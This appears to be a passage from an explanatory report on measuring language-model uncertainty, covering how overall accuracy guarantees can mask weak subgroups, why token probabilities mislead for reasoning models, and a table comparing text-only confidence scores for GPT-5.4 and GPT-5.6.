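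A guarantee over all questions can also hide poor results on some of them. A system that accepts 95% of correct answers on common topics and 45% on rare ones still accepts 90% overall if rare topics make up a tenth of the questions. The guarantee no longer holds when the kind of question changes. If an analyst calibrates on questions with one right answer and users then ask questions with several, the system will reject too many valid answers.

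### Reasoning models without token probabilities

Most of the evidence comes from small open models that answer directly, while many leading models reason before answering and don't expose their token probabilities. The mathematical results still hold for any model. When a question has several valid answers, probability is spread across them, and ten identical answers have zero entropy even if they are all wrong.

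Rankings of scores are harder to apply to other models, because analysts can't compute likelihood, semantic density or Semantic Energy when a company doesn't reveal the model's internal numbers. Even if the company revealed the token probabilities of the final answer, they could mislead. Suppose 60% of a model's chains of reasoning conclude "Edinburgh" and 40% conclude "Glasgow", and the model then writes its conclusion with probability 0.99. The final answer would look almost certain every time, so an analyst would have to make the model repeat its reasoning as well to find the disagreement.

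*Why Don't You Know?* includes a smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using five scores that need only text. These are the PRRs for four of them:

| Model | Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer + ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | EigV | 0.729 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.369 |
| | Deg | 0.690 | 0.269 | 0.397 | 0.317 |
| | Number of groups | 0.441 | 0.182 | 0.355 | 0.280 |
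| | Stated confidence | 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.577 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.6 | EigV | 0.506 | 0.314 | 0.304 | 0.277 |
| | Deg | 0.623 | 0.180 | 0.202 | 0.182 |
| | Number of groups | 0.340 | −0.029 | 0.265 | 0.216 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.387 | 0.422 |

Every score again did best on questions with one right answer. On GPT-5.6, counting groups did slightly worse than chance when several answers were valid.

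When all three kinds of question were mixed, stated confidence was clearly the best of the five scores for both models, and it did better on them than on any of the five older models. Deg, one of the two best methods in Ou and colleagues' comparison, was among the weakest. On questions with one right answer, however, EigV and Deg both beat stated confidence. Lail also found the stated confidence of GPT-5.6 Terra useless for predicting dice, so the advantage may be limited to mixed sets of factual questions. Both models in this test come from one company and predate GPT-6. For a newer reasoning model, it makes sense to start by testing stated confidence and EigV side by side on questions from the intended use, including some with several right answers and some that are unclear.
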